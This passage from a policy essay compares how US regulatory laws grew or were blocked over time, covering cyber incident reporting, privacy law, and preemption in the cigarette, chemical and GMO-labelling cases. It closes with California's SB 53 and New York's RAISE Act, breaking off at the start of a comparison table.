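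| Point | Original bill, February 2012 | Weakened bill, July 2012 | Sharing law, 2015 | Reporting law, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Owners of the most critical systems | The same owners | Any company that chooses to share | Critical infrastructure companies, as a federal rule defines them |
| What they must do | Meet security requirements; report incidents | Report incidents; adopt security practices only if a regulator insists | Nothing | Report attacks and ransom payments |
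| Who checks | The owner or an outside assessor, yearly | Certification for volunteers | Nobody | A federal agency, which can issue subpoenas |
| What happens if they fail | Civil penalties | Loss of benefits, or the regulator's own penalties | Nothing | Subpoena, then a civil lawsuit |

### An attack, a commission and a duty to report

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in its 2019 defence act to agree on a strategy against serious cyberattacks. Lawfare's *Legal Considerations Raised by the U.S. Cyberspace Solarium Commission Report* describes a commission led by sitting legislators along with officials and business representatives. The legislators could therefore introduce the commission's recommendations as bills, which the scientists on California's AI working group could not do with theirs.

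The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *CSC Final Report* (March 2020) argued that the government could not recognise a coordinated campaign if companies did not disclose attacks. It recommended a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report incidents. Regulators would not be allowed to use the reports to punish them, but could still act on violations they discovered in other ways. This limit made the proposal easier for companies to accept, but it also made the reports hard to use for enforcing security standards.

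Two cyberattacks strengthened the argument for requiring companies to report breaches. In December 2020 the security company FireEye revealed that hackers had entered its network through software from SolarWinds. The same campaign had reached several federal departments, and officials learned of it because FireEye chose to disclose its own breach. In May 2021 criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried almost half of the fuel used on the East Coast. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and shut the pipeline for five days, and drivers queued for petrol in several states. The acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is responsible for helping companies with such attacks, told senators that his staff had learned of the attack from the FBI, not from the company.

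In 2012 the Heritage Foundation wanted Congress to start by removing obstacles to voluntary sharing. After the pipeline attack, it moved some way towards compulsion, calling the commission's proposals on disclosure "a commendable starting point" for legislation.

Congress still took ten months to pass a reporting law. A Senate bill of July 2021 would have required reports within 24 hours and allowed daily fines of up to 0.5% of a company's annual revenue. Companies objected that they would spend the first day of a crisis reporting on events they did not yet understand. A later version nearly made it into the defence bill that December, but negotiators dropped it. After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, senators feared retaliation against American networks, and the Senate unanimously passed a reporting bill within a week. President Biden signed it as part of a spending law on 15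 March.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, the same period that SB 1047 would have given AI developers. The 72 hours start when a company reasonably believes that the incident has occurred, so companies don't have to report attacks they haven't noticed. They must report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, which can be before the report on the attack is due.

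Compared with the 2015 sharing law, the reporting requirement is growth, because it turns a voluntary practice into a duty for a large group of companies. But it restores only one piece of the 2012 bill, and even the weakened version of that bill had required incident reports. After ten years, a commission and two famous attacks, supporters had recovered the least controversial part of a bill that the Senate had refused to vote on.

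Pipelines got binding security standards without a new law. The Transportation Security Administration already had legal power over pipeline security but had relied on voluntary guidelines. Three weeks after the Colonial attack, it ordered pipeline owners to report incidents within 12 hours, and in July 2021 it ordered them to adopt specific protections.

EPA had weaker legal authority, and its attempt to regulate the cybersecurity of water systems failed. In March 2023 it told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of those systems, relying on a broad reading of its powers over drinking water. Three states sued, a court suspended the instruction that summer, and EPA withdrew it in October. The original 2012 bill would have given the government clear authority over the most critical systems in both industries.

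### The rule that has not arrived

The 2022 law requires CISA to write a rule setting the details, including which companies must report and which incidents count. The proposed rule of April 2024 would have covered more than 300,000 organisations. Many companies asked for a narrower scope and closer alignment with other federal reporting rules, and CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes part of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security.

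Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported that the rule reached the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. For now, CISA itself can demand reports only from federal civilian agencies. Poireault (2026), in *US*, found that key details of the coming rule were still uncertain in late September. More than four and a half years after Biden signed the law, it had not yet required any private company to report anything, so most of this growth in regulation has yet to take effect.

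The 2015 law has fared worse in one respect, because Congress gave it an expiry date. It expired in the autumn of 2025, and Congress has since renewed it through short extensions with gaps between them. A stopgap funding bill moved the expiry to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December House members introduced another stopgap that would extend the law again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

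Companies are now the strongest defenders of the information sharing law. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, describes a letter in which 35 business groups asked for a ten-year renewal, arguing that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws at machine speed. The House included a ten-year renewal in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate did not. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, wants new limits on CISA in return for renewal because he believes the agency has threatened free speech. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft AI bill that would also extend the law to 2035. Fung and colleagues would expect company support to help a disclosure law last. That support has kept this one alive, but one committee chair has prevented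 the lasting renewal that the Trump administration and most of the affected industries want.

### The privacy bill that Congress cut in 1974

The Solarium Commission also recommended a national law on data security and privacy (Paul, Weiss 2020, a client summary). Congress has not passed one. It came closest to starting work on such a law almost half a century before that recommendation.

In May 1974 Senator Sam Ervin, who had led the Senate's Watergate investigation, introduced S. 3418, a bill to regulate the personal records kept by federal, state and local governments and by private organisations. A permanent Federal Privacy Board would have investigated violations. Businesses objected to the cost, and many legislators thought they knew too little about private record-keeping to regulate it. A Senate committee removed the private sector from the bill and reduced the board to a mainly advisory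 commission. President Ford opposed any separate privacy agency, and the House bill did not include one.

Ford signed the compromise, the Privacy Act of 1974, on 31 December. Its binding requirements go beyond disclosure but apply only to federal agencies, not companies. Agencies must publish a notice describing each set of personal records they keep, let people see and correct their own records, and limit whom they share them with. People can sue an agency that breaks the rules. Instead of a board, Congress created the seven-member Privacy Protection Study Commission and told it to report within about two years on whether the rules should reach further.

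The commission published *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* in July 1977, with about 160 recommendations. It advised against one law for the whole private sector and proposed separate rules for banks, insurers, credit companies and hospitals that would let people see their records and challenge mistakes. It wanted most of its recommendations for employers to be voluntary. It also asked for a permanent federal body to oversee privacy, which would have restored part of what Congress had just removed.

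Hardly any of these recommendations became law, and Congress never created the permanent body. The exact number depends on how closely a statute has to match a recommendation. The clearest early example is the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which restricted federal access to bank records. President Carter proposed a wider set of bills in 1979, but the House rejected the one on medical records the next year. National rules on medical privacy took effect only in 2003, under a 1996 law on health insurance.

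Congress passed privacy laws for particular kinds of records. In 1988 it protected video rental records, after a newspaper published a list of films that Judge Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, had rented. It passed a law on children's websites in 1998 and one on financial companies in 1999. In July 2022 a House committee approved a general privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the bill expired at the end of the session without a vote of the full House. A successor failed in 2024.

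### Lock-in, or only no growth?

Congress has not passed a general privacy law in the fifty years since the Privacy Act, but nothing in the act could have kept one out. It does not preempt state privacy laws for companies or make a later federal law harder to pass. Congress also kept legislating on privacy.

The act might have reduced the pressure for a broader law. It passed at the height of public anger over Watergate and gave legislators a response to the government abuse that people had just seen. The study commission then advised them against a general law. After that, each sectoral law satisfied one group, such as parents or patients, that might otherwise have joined a campaign for everyone. This is plausible, but the same history is equally consistent with a Congress that never wanted to regulate company records. The committee removed the private sector before the act passed, so the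 opposition was already strong enough to keep companies out.

The histories of Canada and Australia make it less likely that a narrow first law locks a country in. Canada's Privacy Act of 1983 and Australia's of 1988 also applied mainly to the national government, but both countries extended privacy rules to private companies in 2000.

Unlike the United States, both also had a permanent privacy commissioner who could report publicly on gaps in the law. Both wanted to satisfy the European Union, which had restricted transfers of personal data to countries with weak protection. In 2000 the United States negotiated an arrangement that let individual companies promise to follow European principles. That arrangement is more likely than the 1974 act to have relieved the pressure on Congress in those years, if anything did.

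The recent bills failed for different reasons. By 2022 many companies wanted a federal law if it replaced the growing number of state laws, but California's representatives would not accept a federal law that capped protections below their state's standard. Legislators also disagreed about whether individuals should be able to sue. The federal privacy case is best described as one of no growth. Of the decisions made in 1974, abolishing the board may have mattered most, because it left no official whose job was to ask for further privacy legislation.

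### Voters expanded California's privacy law

California began with narrow disclosure laws. A 2002 law made organisations tell people when hackers had obtained their data, and a 2003 law made websites post a privacy policy. Neither law limited what data a company could collect or sell.

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, paid for a campaign to put a stronger privacy law before voters in November 2018. His supporters collected more than 600,000 signatures. Technology and telecommunications companies gave money to defeat the measure, but opposing it became more embarrassing in March 2018, when newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Mactaggart offered to withdraw the measure if the Legislature passed an acceptable law by 28 June, the last day he could withdraw it. Both houses passed the California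 Consumer Privacy Act unanimously that day, and Governor Brown signed it.

Industry had good reason to accept the deal, because the Legislature can amend an ordinary statute whenever it likes but can change a law that voters passed only as far as the measure allows. The companies expected to soften the act before it took effect in 2020. In 2019 they supported a series of bills to narrow it, and some of the more limited ones passed.

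Mactaggart responded with a second measure, Proposition 24, which 56% of voters approved in November 2020. It created the California Privacy Protection Agency, with guaranteed funding of $10 million a year. It also let legislators amend the privacy law by a simple majority only if the change furthered the purpose of protecting privacy, so weakening the law generally takes another ballot measure. Some privacy campaigners opposed Proposition 24 because it let companies charge more to customers who refused to share their data.

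The state expanded its register of data brokers without a ballot measure. Data brokers sell information about people they have no direct dealings with. A 2019 law required little of them beyond registering with the Attorney General each year. In 2023 the Legislature passed the Delete Act over the opposition of advertising groups. The act moved the register to the new privacy agency and ordered the agency to build a website where people can tell every registered broker to delete their data with one request. The site opened in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing the requests that August.

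| Point | Privacy law, 2018 | After the 2020 measure | Broker register, 2019 | After the 2023 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies with over $25 million in revenue, data on 50,000 people, households or devices, or half their revenue from selling data | The same, but 100,000 people or households | Data brokers | Data brokers |
| What they must do | Disclose data, delete it and stop selling it on request | Also correct errors, limit the use of sensitive data and, for some, assess risks | Register yearly | Also check the state's deletion list every 45 days |
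| Who checks | Attorney General | Also the new agency; yearly cybersecurity audits for some from 2028 | Attorney General | New agency; outside audit every three years from 2028 |
| What happens if they fail | $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if intentional, after 30 days to fix it | Similar fines, without the guaranteed 30 days | $100 a day | $200 a day, and $200 a day for each request ignored |

Penalties grew much larger. A broker that failed to register for 30 days faced a fine of $3,000 under the 2019 law. A broker that ignores 1,000 deletion requests for 30 days now faces up to $6 million (1,000 × 30 × $200). The privacy law became narrower in one way, because raising its threshold to 100,000 people exempted some small companies.

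The register also helped make the stronger law practical. A single deletion request works only if the state knows which companies to send it to, and by 2023 several hundred brokers had registered. Australia similarly used emissions reports to apply its limits to individual sites.

### Why the results differ

Attacks explain when the cybersecurity laws passed better than how strong they were. The bank attacks of 2012 did not win the sponsors any of the votes they needed. The Colonial attack stopped people from buying petrol, but even it led only to a reporting law and to protections that an agency could already order. Breaches of personal data rarely disrupt daily life in this way. In 2017 hackers took the records of about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit-reporting company, and Congress responded by making it free to freeze one's credit file.

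Industry opposed the laws in every case, so opposition alone can't explain why some grew. The cases differed in whether companies could avoid a law by waiting. In the Senate, 41 members can block a bill, and 47 opposed the 2012 standards. In California, companies faced a deadline after which the decision would go to voters.

The ballot measure is the strongest explanation for California's privacy law, but it depended on someone rich enough to pay for one. Washington state also lets citizens put laws on the ballot, but nobody used a ballot measure to pass a general privacy law when the Legislature failed to do so several years running. Virginia's voters can't propose laws, yet the state passed a general privacy law in 2021. It is weaker than California's, large technology companies supported it, and only the Attorney General can enforce it. A ballot threat does not seem necessary to get a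 privacy law, but it probably helps to get a strict one, and Proposition 24 protected California's from later cuts.

A permanent agency may matter as much. California's privacy agency supported the Delete Act, took over the register and in 2025 completed rules on audits and risk assessments. CISA has played part of that role in cybersecurity, although it has spent four years on one rule. There has been no equivalent federal agency for privacy. The Federal Trade Commission has mainly been able to punish companies for unfair practices or for breaking their own privacy promises, much as California can fine an AI developer for ignoring its own safety framework. An agency's effect is hard to separate from that of the political support that created it, because a legislature or electorate willing to fund a privacy regulator is also more likely to want stricter rules.

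## When did a narrower law keep out a stronger one?

The Privacy Act of 1974 left Congress and the states free to protect personal data better, but three other American laws hindered stronger rules. In 1965 Congress required a warning on cigarette packs and barred regulators and states from requiring a stronger one. In 1976 it let EPA restrict dangerous chemicals, but only with proof that the agency seldom managed to produce. In 2016 it made food companies disclose genetically modified ingredients, but overrode Vermont's existing requirement for a plainer label.

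### Cigarettes: Congress stopped a finished rule

In January 1964 an expert committee set up by the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health officer, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. A week later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, proposed a rule. After hearings it decided that cigarette advertising was misleading and that advertisers had to warn people of the danger, according to the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse's *History of Tobacco Regulation*. The final rule, issued that June, required every pack and advertisement to disclose that smoking is "dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases". Warnings in advertisements were due to start in July 1965.

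They did not start for another seven years. That July, Congress passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act, which required a single line on the pack: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The act's preemption clause, reproduced on FindLaw, barred any government body from requiring any other statement about smoking and health on a pack, or any such statement at all in advertisements for properly labelled cigarettes. The Congressional Research Service notes that the bar on the FTC's advertising rule ran only through June 1969, but the bar on other pack warnings had no end date. Bommasani and colleagues report that cigarette companies had lobbied for the single line and fought stronger state proposals, including a South Dakota bill to put a skull and crossbones on packs.

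The law was plainly an obstacle here, because the FTC had already finished the stronger rule and Congress forbade it. It is less clear that the advertising warnings would have appeared on time without the act. The companies denied that the FTC had power to issue general rules of this kind, and an appeals court did not settle the point in the agency's favour until 1973. The best defence of the act is that a lawsuit could have delayed both warnings for years, whereas the weak pack label appeared in January 1966. The other defence was uniformity, and the U.S. Code (2008) still listed among the act's purposes that "diverse, nonuniform, and confusing" rules should not impede commerce.

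Three government bodies moved to restrict cigarette advertising in the five months before the clause expired, which gives a rough indication of how much it had been holding back. In February 1969 the Federal Communications Commission proposed banning cigarette advertising from radio and television. In May the FTC revived its plan for warnings in advertisements, and in June the California Senate voted to ban cigarette advertising altogether. The medical evidence had grown since 1965 and would also have pushed them to act, but it doesn't explain why they all acted at that time.

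Congress intervened again before any of them had finished. The Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969, which President Nixon signed in April 1970, banned cigarette commercials on radio and television from January 1971 and changed the pack warning from "may be hazardous" to "is dangerous". In exchange, it barred states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds, this time with no expiry date. It also barred the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements until July 1971. In 1972 the main manufacturers agreed to include warnings.

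The act therefore expanded federal regulation while preempting some state regulation. The broadcast ban went well beyond disclosure, but it hurt the companies less than it seemed to. Since 1967, stations that carried cigarette commercials had been required to give airtime to anti-smoking messages, and most of those messages disappeared along with the commercials. Smoking per adult fell while the messages ran and rose for a few years afterwards.

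### How the label came to limit lawsuits

Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey woman who began smoking in 1942, sued three cigarette companies in 1983 and died of lung cancer the following year. The companies argued that the two labelling acts protected them from liability for anything they had done after 1965 (LSU Law, *Supreme Court Rules Cigarette Labeling Act Preempts Some State Tort Law Claims*).

The Supreme Court decided *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* in 1992 by comparing the wording of the 1965 and 1969 acts. The 1965 act stopped legislatures and agencies from requiring other statements but did not bar lawsuits. The 1969 act was broader and barred any state "requirement or prohibition" based on smoking and health that concerned advertising. A court that orders a company to pay for an inadequate warning is in effect requiring a better one, so smokers could not claim that advertisements after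 1969 should have carried clearer warnings. They could still sue for fraud, breaking an explicit promise about the product, or conspiring to hide the evidence.

Legislators in 1969 mostly argued about labels and commercials, so probably few of them expected to limit smokers' rights in court 22 years later. As with the car-safety cases of 2000 and 2011, nobody knew how much state law the federal law displaced until a court ruled.

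The claims that survived mattered because states relied largely on fraud and consumer protection law when they sued to recover the cost of treating smokers. Bommasani and colleagues put the payments due in the first 25 years of the 1998 settlement at between $200 billion and $240 billion. The settlement also ended billboard advertising for cigarettes, so the states got by contract some of what the 1969 act stopped them from requiring by law. When Massachusetts tried to restrict outdoor cigarette advertising near schools by regulation, the Supreme Court struck the rule down in 2001 because of the same act.

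Congress changed the pack warnings in 1984, when it introduced four that rotate, and much more thoroughly in 2009, when it ordered large warnings with pictures. The 2009 law also gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over the contents and marketing of tobacco products, and let states restrict when and where companies advertise cigarettes, though not what the advertisements say. The warnings in the U.S. Congress' *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (2020) include "Cigarettes cause cancer" and "Smoking can kill you". Canada had required pictures since 2001, but a U.S. court rejected FDA's first set in 2012, and a federal judge in Texas blocked the replacement in January 2025. More than 15 years after the law passed, packs still carried the warnings of 1984. These delays came from litigation over free speech and over FDA's rule, and no longer from the bargain of 1965.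 But states still can't require their own warnings on packs, 61 years after Congress first forbade it.

### Chemicals: notice before manufacture

In 1971 the Council on Environmental Quality proposed a law to find and control dangerous chemicals that other statutes missed (Congressional Research Service (2013)). The council is a permanent office that advises the president, so it was an expert commission only in a loose sense. Both houses of Congress passed bills in 1972 and again in 1973 but could not agree on a single text, largely because they disagreed about how far EPA should screen new chemicals before sale. According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, environmental groups as well as industry opposed the legislation, and Congress compromised in 1976 as it was about to adjourn in an election year. President Ford signed the Toxic Substances Control Act that October.

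The act set up a system of notice rather than approval. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explained in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) how the system worked in practice. The figures that follow come from that report.

A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify EPA at least 90 days beforehand. The notice identified the chemical and estimated how much the company would make, how people would use it and who might come into contact with it. The company had to submit any safety test results it already had but did not have to run new tests. Such tests could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and only about 15% of notices included health or safety data.

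EPA then compared the molecule with similar tested ones and sent about a fifth of the notices on to a fuller review. If it suspected a danger, it could restrict the chemical until the company supplied more data, but it had to justify doing so. If it did nothing before the review period ended, the company could begin production. The estimates in the notice were not binding, so a chemical that EPA had cleared on the basis of a small output could later go into far more products unless the agency had written a special rule for it.

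The notice requirement still had some effect. EPA's reviews of the 32,000 new chemicals submitted by 2005 led to some action on more than 3,500, or about 11%. Companies withdrew more than 1,600 notices, sometimes after learning that EPA meant to impose controls, and the agency issued orders on more than 1,200 chemicals. These figures are the strongest evidence for the act's defenders, who could also point out that before 1976 nobody in government had even a list of the chemicals on sale. The public learned much less than EPA did, because companies claimed some information as confidential in about 95% of notices.

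Companies did not have to file a notice for chemicals already in use, which numbered about 62,000 when EPA began its reviews in 1979 and included asbestos. To make a company test one, EPA first had to show that existing data were inadequate, and that the chemical either might pose an unreasonable risk or was made in large amounts with substantial exposure. The risk was hard to show without the tests EPA was trying to require. Writing a single testing rule could take two to ten years. By 2005 EPA had internally reviewed about 2% of the 62,000 chemicals and required tests for fewer than 200.

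The exemption also favoured old chemicals over new ones. A company with a possible replacement for a toxic solvent had to file a notice and might be ordered to run tests, while the solvent's makers could keep selling it.

### How the asbestos ban failed in court

To restrict an existing chemical, EPA had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk, weigh the benefits of using it and the cost of restricting it, and choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. A court could strike down a rule that lacked substantial evidence, a stricter test than most agency rules face. EPA chose asbestos as its test case because few substances had a better-documented link to cancer. It announced its plans in 1979 and issued a rule in July 1989 that banned most asbestos products in stages.

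In October 1991, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the rule back to EPA in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The court ranked the measures listed in the statute from warning labels up to a complete ban. It held that EPA had to start with the lightest measure and calculate the costs and benefits of each before it could justify a ban. EPA had compared only a ban and no further regulation.

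In an invented example, strict workplace limits would save 150 lives for $100 million, and a ban would save 200 for $450 million. The ban costs $2.25 million per life on average, but the limits alone would save 150 of those people, so each of the other 50 lives costs $7 million. A judge who sees only the average can't tell whether the ban is worth the extra $350 million.

EPA estimated that its asbestos rule would save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting for time, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. The cost per life saved varied widely between products. The ban on asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives for $128 million to $227 million, or at least $43 million each. The agency replied that it had not counted lives saved after 2000. The judges thought this made the analysis worse, since a 20-year-old starting work that year would remain at risk for decades after the calculation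 stopped. They also faulted EPA for not examining whether substitutes might cause cancer too.

Some of the criticism was fair, but the judges asked for more than any agency could easily do. They wrote that a ban could not stand if any other regulation would achieve an acceptable level of risk, so an agency might have to rule out every alternative a lawyer could propose. The part of the rule that survived was mainly a ban on new uses, according to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*.

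Before the 2016 reform, EPA had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals under this part of the act, the last in 1990. They were PCBs (oily compounds used in electrical equipment), certain aerosol propellants, dioxin, asbestos and one form of chromium. Congress had ordered the PCB restrictions in the act itself, and the court undid most of the asbestos rule, which leaves three others out of about 62,000 existing chemicals.

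### Did the statute fail, or the agency?

Rachel Rothschild, a law professor who read EPA's internal records, argues in *Unreasonable Risk* (2023) that EPA could have met the burden of proof, which most reformers had blamed for 25 years. The White House budget office caused most of the ten-year delay. After lobbying by the industry, it pressed EPA to leave asbestos to the workplace safety agency. EPA officials also disliked putting a money value on lives and declined to do it. If they had valued the 202 deaths they counted, the benefits would have come to about $330 million, against costs of $450 million. Including deaths among the general public, which the agency had left out, would have raised the benefits above the costs.

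EPA did not try again, though its general counsel at the time thought a revised rule could succeed. Rothschild found the staff demoralised and political appointees unenthusiastic. Companies were also giving up asbestos without a ban. During President Reagan's first term, American consumption was already more than two-thirds below its 1973 peak.

I find this convincing for asbestos but less so for other chemicals. Scientists could estimate how many cancers a given exposure to asbestos would cause, which Rothschild acknowledges they could not do for many other chemicals. The case for banning those chemicals would have had to rely on unquantified benefits, which the court had refused to give much weight. EPA officials told GAO in 1994 that they would probably not attempt another broad ban, and they had not issued one by the 2016 reform. A heavy burden of proof can deter an agency that expects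 to lose, even if it might have met the burden.

The 1976 act did not block EPA's asbestos ban in the way that the cigarette act blocked the FTC's rule, because without it EPA would have had no general power to ban asbestos products. It could have kept out a stronger law only by making Congress less willing to pass one. Congress did leave the core of the act alone for 40 years, adding separate titles on asbestos in schools, radon and lead. But it also passed no major revision of any other environmental law between 1996 and 2016, which suggests a general stalemate over environmental law.

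Europe is a partial comparison. It also exempted the roughly 100,000 chemicals already on its market from the tests it required for new ones. In 2006 the EU passed a law that made companies register both old and new chemicals and supply the safety data. A similar exemption lasted about 25 years there and 40 in the United States. The exemption alone did not prevent reform in either place, and American politics probably explains much of the difference.

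### The states forced a reform

The 1976 act let states ban a chemical outright even where EPA had regulated it. By the 2010s, states had passed more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards, by a count Rothschild cites. Because manufacturers rarely make separate products for separate states, a few strict laws could change products sold nationwide. After Maine restricted BPA, a plastics ingredient, in children's products, the toymaker Hasbro removed it from all its toys.

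Chemical companies then wanted a national law to replace the state ones, and Republicans who had resisted reform became willing to negotiate. The result was the Lautenberg Act of June 2016. *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (Yen and Bowers, 2021) attributes the act partly to long-standing concern that EPA had too little authority.

| Point | Act of 1976 | After the 2016 reform |
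|---|---|---|
| New chemicals | Company may start if EPA does nothing in time | EPA must first reach a finding on the risk |
| Existing chemicals | EPA may review them | EPA must review them in order of priority, with deadlines |
| Deciding whether a risk is unreasonable | EPA weighs costs | EPA may not consider costs |
| Choosing the restriction | Least burdensome adequate measure | Enough to remove the unreasonable risk, after considering costs |
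| States | May ban a chemical outright | May not restrict a use that EPA has found safe enough |

In exchange, the law preempts some state rules. If EPA finds that a use of a chemical poses no unreasonable risk, states can't restrict that use, although limits they imposed before 22 April 2016 remain. An early draft would have stopped new state rules as soon as EPA began studying a chemical, but legislators from states with strong programmes got that provision softened. Rothschild thinks Democrats made a bad bargain, because an unsympathetic administration can reach a finding of no unreasonable risk by leaving out some of the ways people are exposed to a chemical. She argues that EPA did this during President Trump's first term.

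The reform did produce restrictions. In 2024 EPA issued final rules on five chemicals, as many chemicals or chemical groups as it had restricted in the 40 years between the original act and the reform. One rule banned the only kind of asbestos American companies still imported, 35 years after the first attempt at a ban. Clean Water Action's *Protect the Toxic Substances Control Act from the Chemical Lobby*, a campaign page, also credits the act with bans on two dangerous solvents. In 2025 the Trump administration said it would reconsider the asbestos rule, then dropped the idea within weeks.

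By 2026 the argument had moved back to Congress, partly because EPA's authority to charge companies for its reviews was due to expire that year. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that in August more than 30 scientists, health professionals and campaigners urged senators not to weaken the act. In November Democrats won both houses, as Aidala (2026) notes in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, so a bill that weakens the act will be much harder to pass from January 2027.

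### Modified food: four weeks of Vermont's label

In November 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on food made from genetically modified crops. It lost by about 51% to 49% after opponents, mostly seed and food companies, outspent supporters by roughly five to one. Unlike SB 1047, it was a disclosure measure, and the dispute was about how plain companies' disclosure had to be.

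Campaigners turned to state legislatures. Connecticut and Maine passed laws that would take effect only if enough neighbouring states joined them. Vermont's law of May 2014 had no such condition. It required the words "produced with genetic engineering" on packaged food from 1 July 2016, with fines of up to $1,000 a day for each product. Food companies sued, but a federal judge refused to suspend the labelling requirement. In early 2016 Campbell Soup, General Mills and others announced that they would print the words on packs nationwide, because separate packaging for one small state made no sense.

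That May the National Academies, the scientific advisers who also studied car rollovers, published a long review of genetically modified crops. It found no good evidence that food from the crops on sale was riskier to eat than food from conventional ones. Both supporters and opponents of compulsory labels could cite the review, because it concluded that safety did not justify them but that people might want them for other reasons, which science could not settle.

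President Obama signed the federal disclosure law on 29 July 2016. It immediately overrode every state's labelling requirement, including Vermont's, which had been in force for four weeks. The federal law let companies use printed text, a symbol or a digital link such as a QR code, which shoppers must scan with a phone. The Department of Agriculture could audit a company's records and publish what it found, but could not fine the company or recall the food. The department finished its rule in December 2018, and compliance became compulsory in January 2022, so for almost five and a half years no American law in force required such a label.

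This is as clear a case of preemption as the cigarette act, and in one respect clearer. Vermont's rule had survived its first court test and was already changing packs across the country, so we don't have to guess whether it would have taken effect. The weaker federal law can't be defended as bringing Vermont protection sooner, but it did eventually give people in the other 49 states a legal right to disclosure that most of their legislatures had never granted.

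The case for uniformity was stronger here. Vermont has about 0.2% of the country's population, and it is fair to ask why it should decide what appears on cereal boxes in Texas. Cost estimates depended almost entirely on whether companies were expected to switch to more expensive ingredients to avoid the label. The estimate in a study funded by the biotechnology industry was about $500 a year for a family of four in New York, based on the assumption that they would. The estimate in a study for Consumers Union, which supported labels, was $2.30 a person, and mostly covered the labelling itself. Companies also feared that a label would look like a warning, but in later surveys by the economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk, opposition to genetically modified food in Vermont fell by 19% relative to the rest of the country once labels appeared. The labels were on shelves only briefly, so the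 effect might not have lasted.

QR codes were the most disputed part. The law required the department to study whether shoppers could use them, and 85% of participants in that study ran into technical problems. The department then also let companies offer a text-message service. In September 2022 a federal judge in California ruled that this did not solve the problem, because a company could still choose the code alone, but he left the rule in force while the department reconsidered. In October 2025 an appeals court also rejected an exemption for highly refined foods, such as sugar and oil from modified crops, in which laboratories can't detect the altered genes. Campaigners had won back some of what they had lost by enforcing the federal law through the courts, which is slower than passing a new state law but was the only route left to them.

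The loss to safety was small, because no binding safety requirement disappeared and the National Academies had found no hazard for a label to warn about. Vermont's shoppers did lose a sentence on the label that they could read without a phone.

### How long the barriers lasted

| Point | Cigarettes, 1965 | Chemicals, 1976 | Modified food, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Cigarette makers and importers | Makers and importers of industrial chemicals | Food companies, except very small ones |
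| What they must do | Print one warning on packs | Notify EPA before making a new chemical | Disclose by text, symbol or digital link |
| Who checks | Federal agencies | EPA | Department of Agriculture, through audits |
| What happens if they fail | Fine of up to $10,000 | Up to $25,000 a day | Department publishes its findings |
| What the law kept out | FTC's advertising rule; stronger pack warnings | Most limits on existing chemicals | Vermont's printed label |
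| How long | Advertising rule: to 1971; state pack warnings: still barred | 40 years | Still in force after 10 years |
| What ended it | Expiry date, for the FTC | State laws, which made industry want reform | Nothing yet, though courts have rejected parts of the rule |

The only preemption clause that lapsed was the one with an expiry date, and even then Congress renewed the bar on the FTC for two more years. The clauses without a date have survived every later revision of the cigarette laws. An expiry date makes the companies that benefit from the barrier go back to Congress and offer something for it, as the cigarette makers did when they offered to give up their commercials, though it does not guarantee a stronger rule. A 2026 draft of a federal AI law would put an expiry date on its own override of state rules.

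The burden of proof in the chemicals act also lasted a long time, but the act left states free to pass their own laws, which eventually gave the industry a reason to accept a stronger federal one. Tobacco campaigners could not use state laws to create similar pressure over labels or advertising, so they had to rely on lawsuits. The 2016 reform removed the burden that had stopped EPA, but it also let EPA's findings block state action. If the agency declares enough uses safe, it will be much harder to rebuild the pressure that led to that reform.

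## Has California's AI law grown since it passed?

SB 53 does not prevent the California Legislature from passing a stronger law, but by December 2026 legislators had not yet changed the duties SB 53 imposes. They had passed two laws about auditors. New York and Illinois had copied much of SB 53, and Illinois had also required outside audits. On 7 December a California legislator introduced AB 1, which would expand SB 53 on all four points.

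### New York signed a strong bill and then rewrote it

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, a few weeks before Wiener added disclosure duties to SB 53. The RAISE Act resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53 because it barred companies from releasing frontier models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislative leaders agreed to replace most of the text. New York governors often sign a bill as passed once legislators agree to enact changes, called chapter amendments, early in the next session. MultiState had noted that autumn that Hochul's signature might align the two states' rules. It did, because the new text took much of its wording from SB 53 and dropped the ban on release. The rewritten act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

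| Point | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as rewritten |
|---|---|---|
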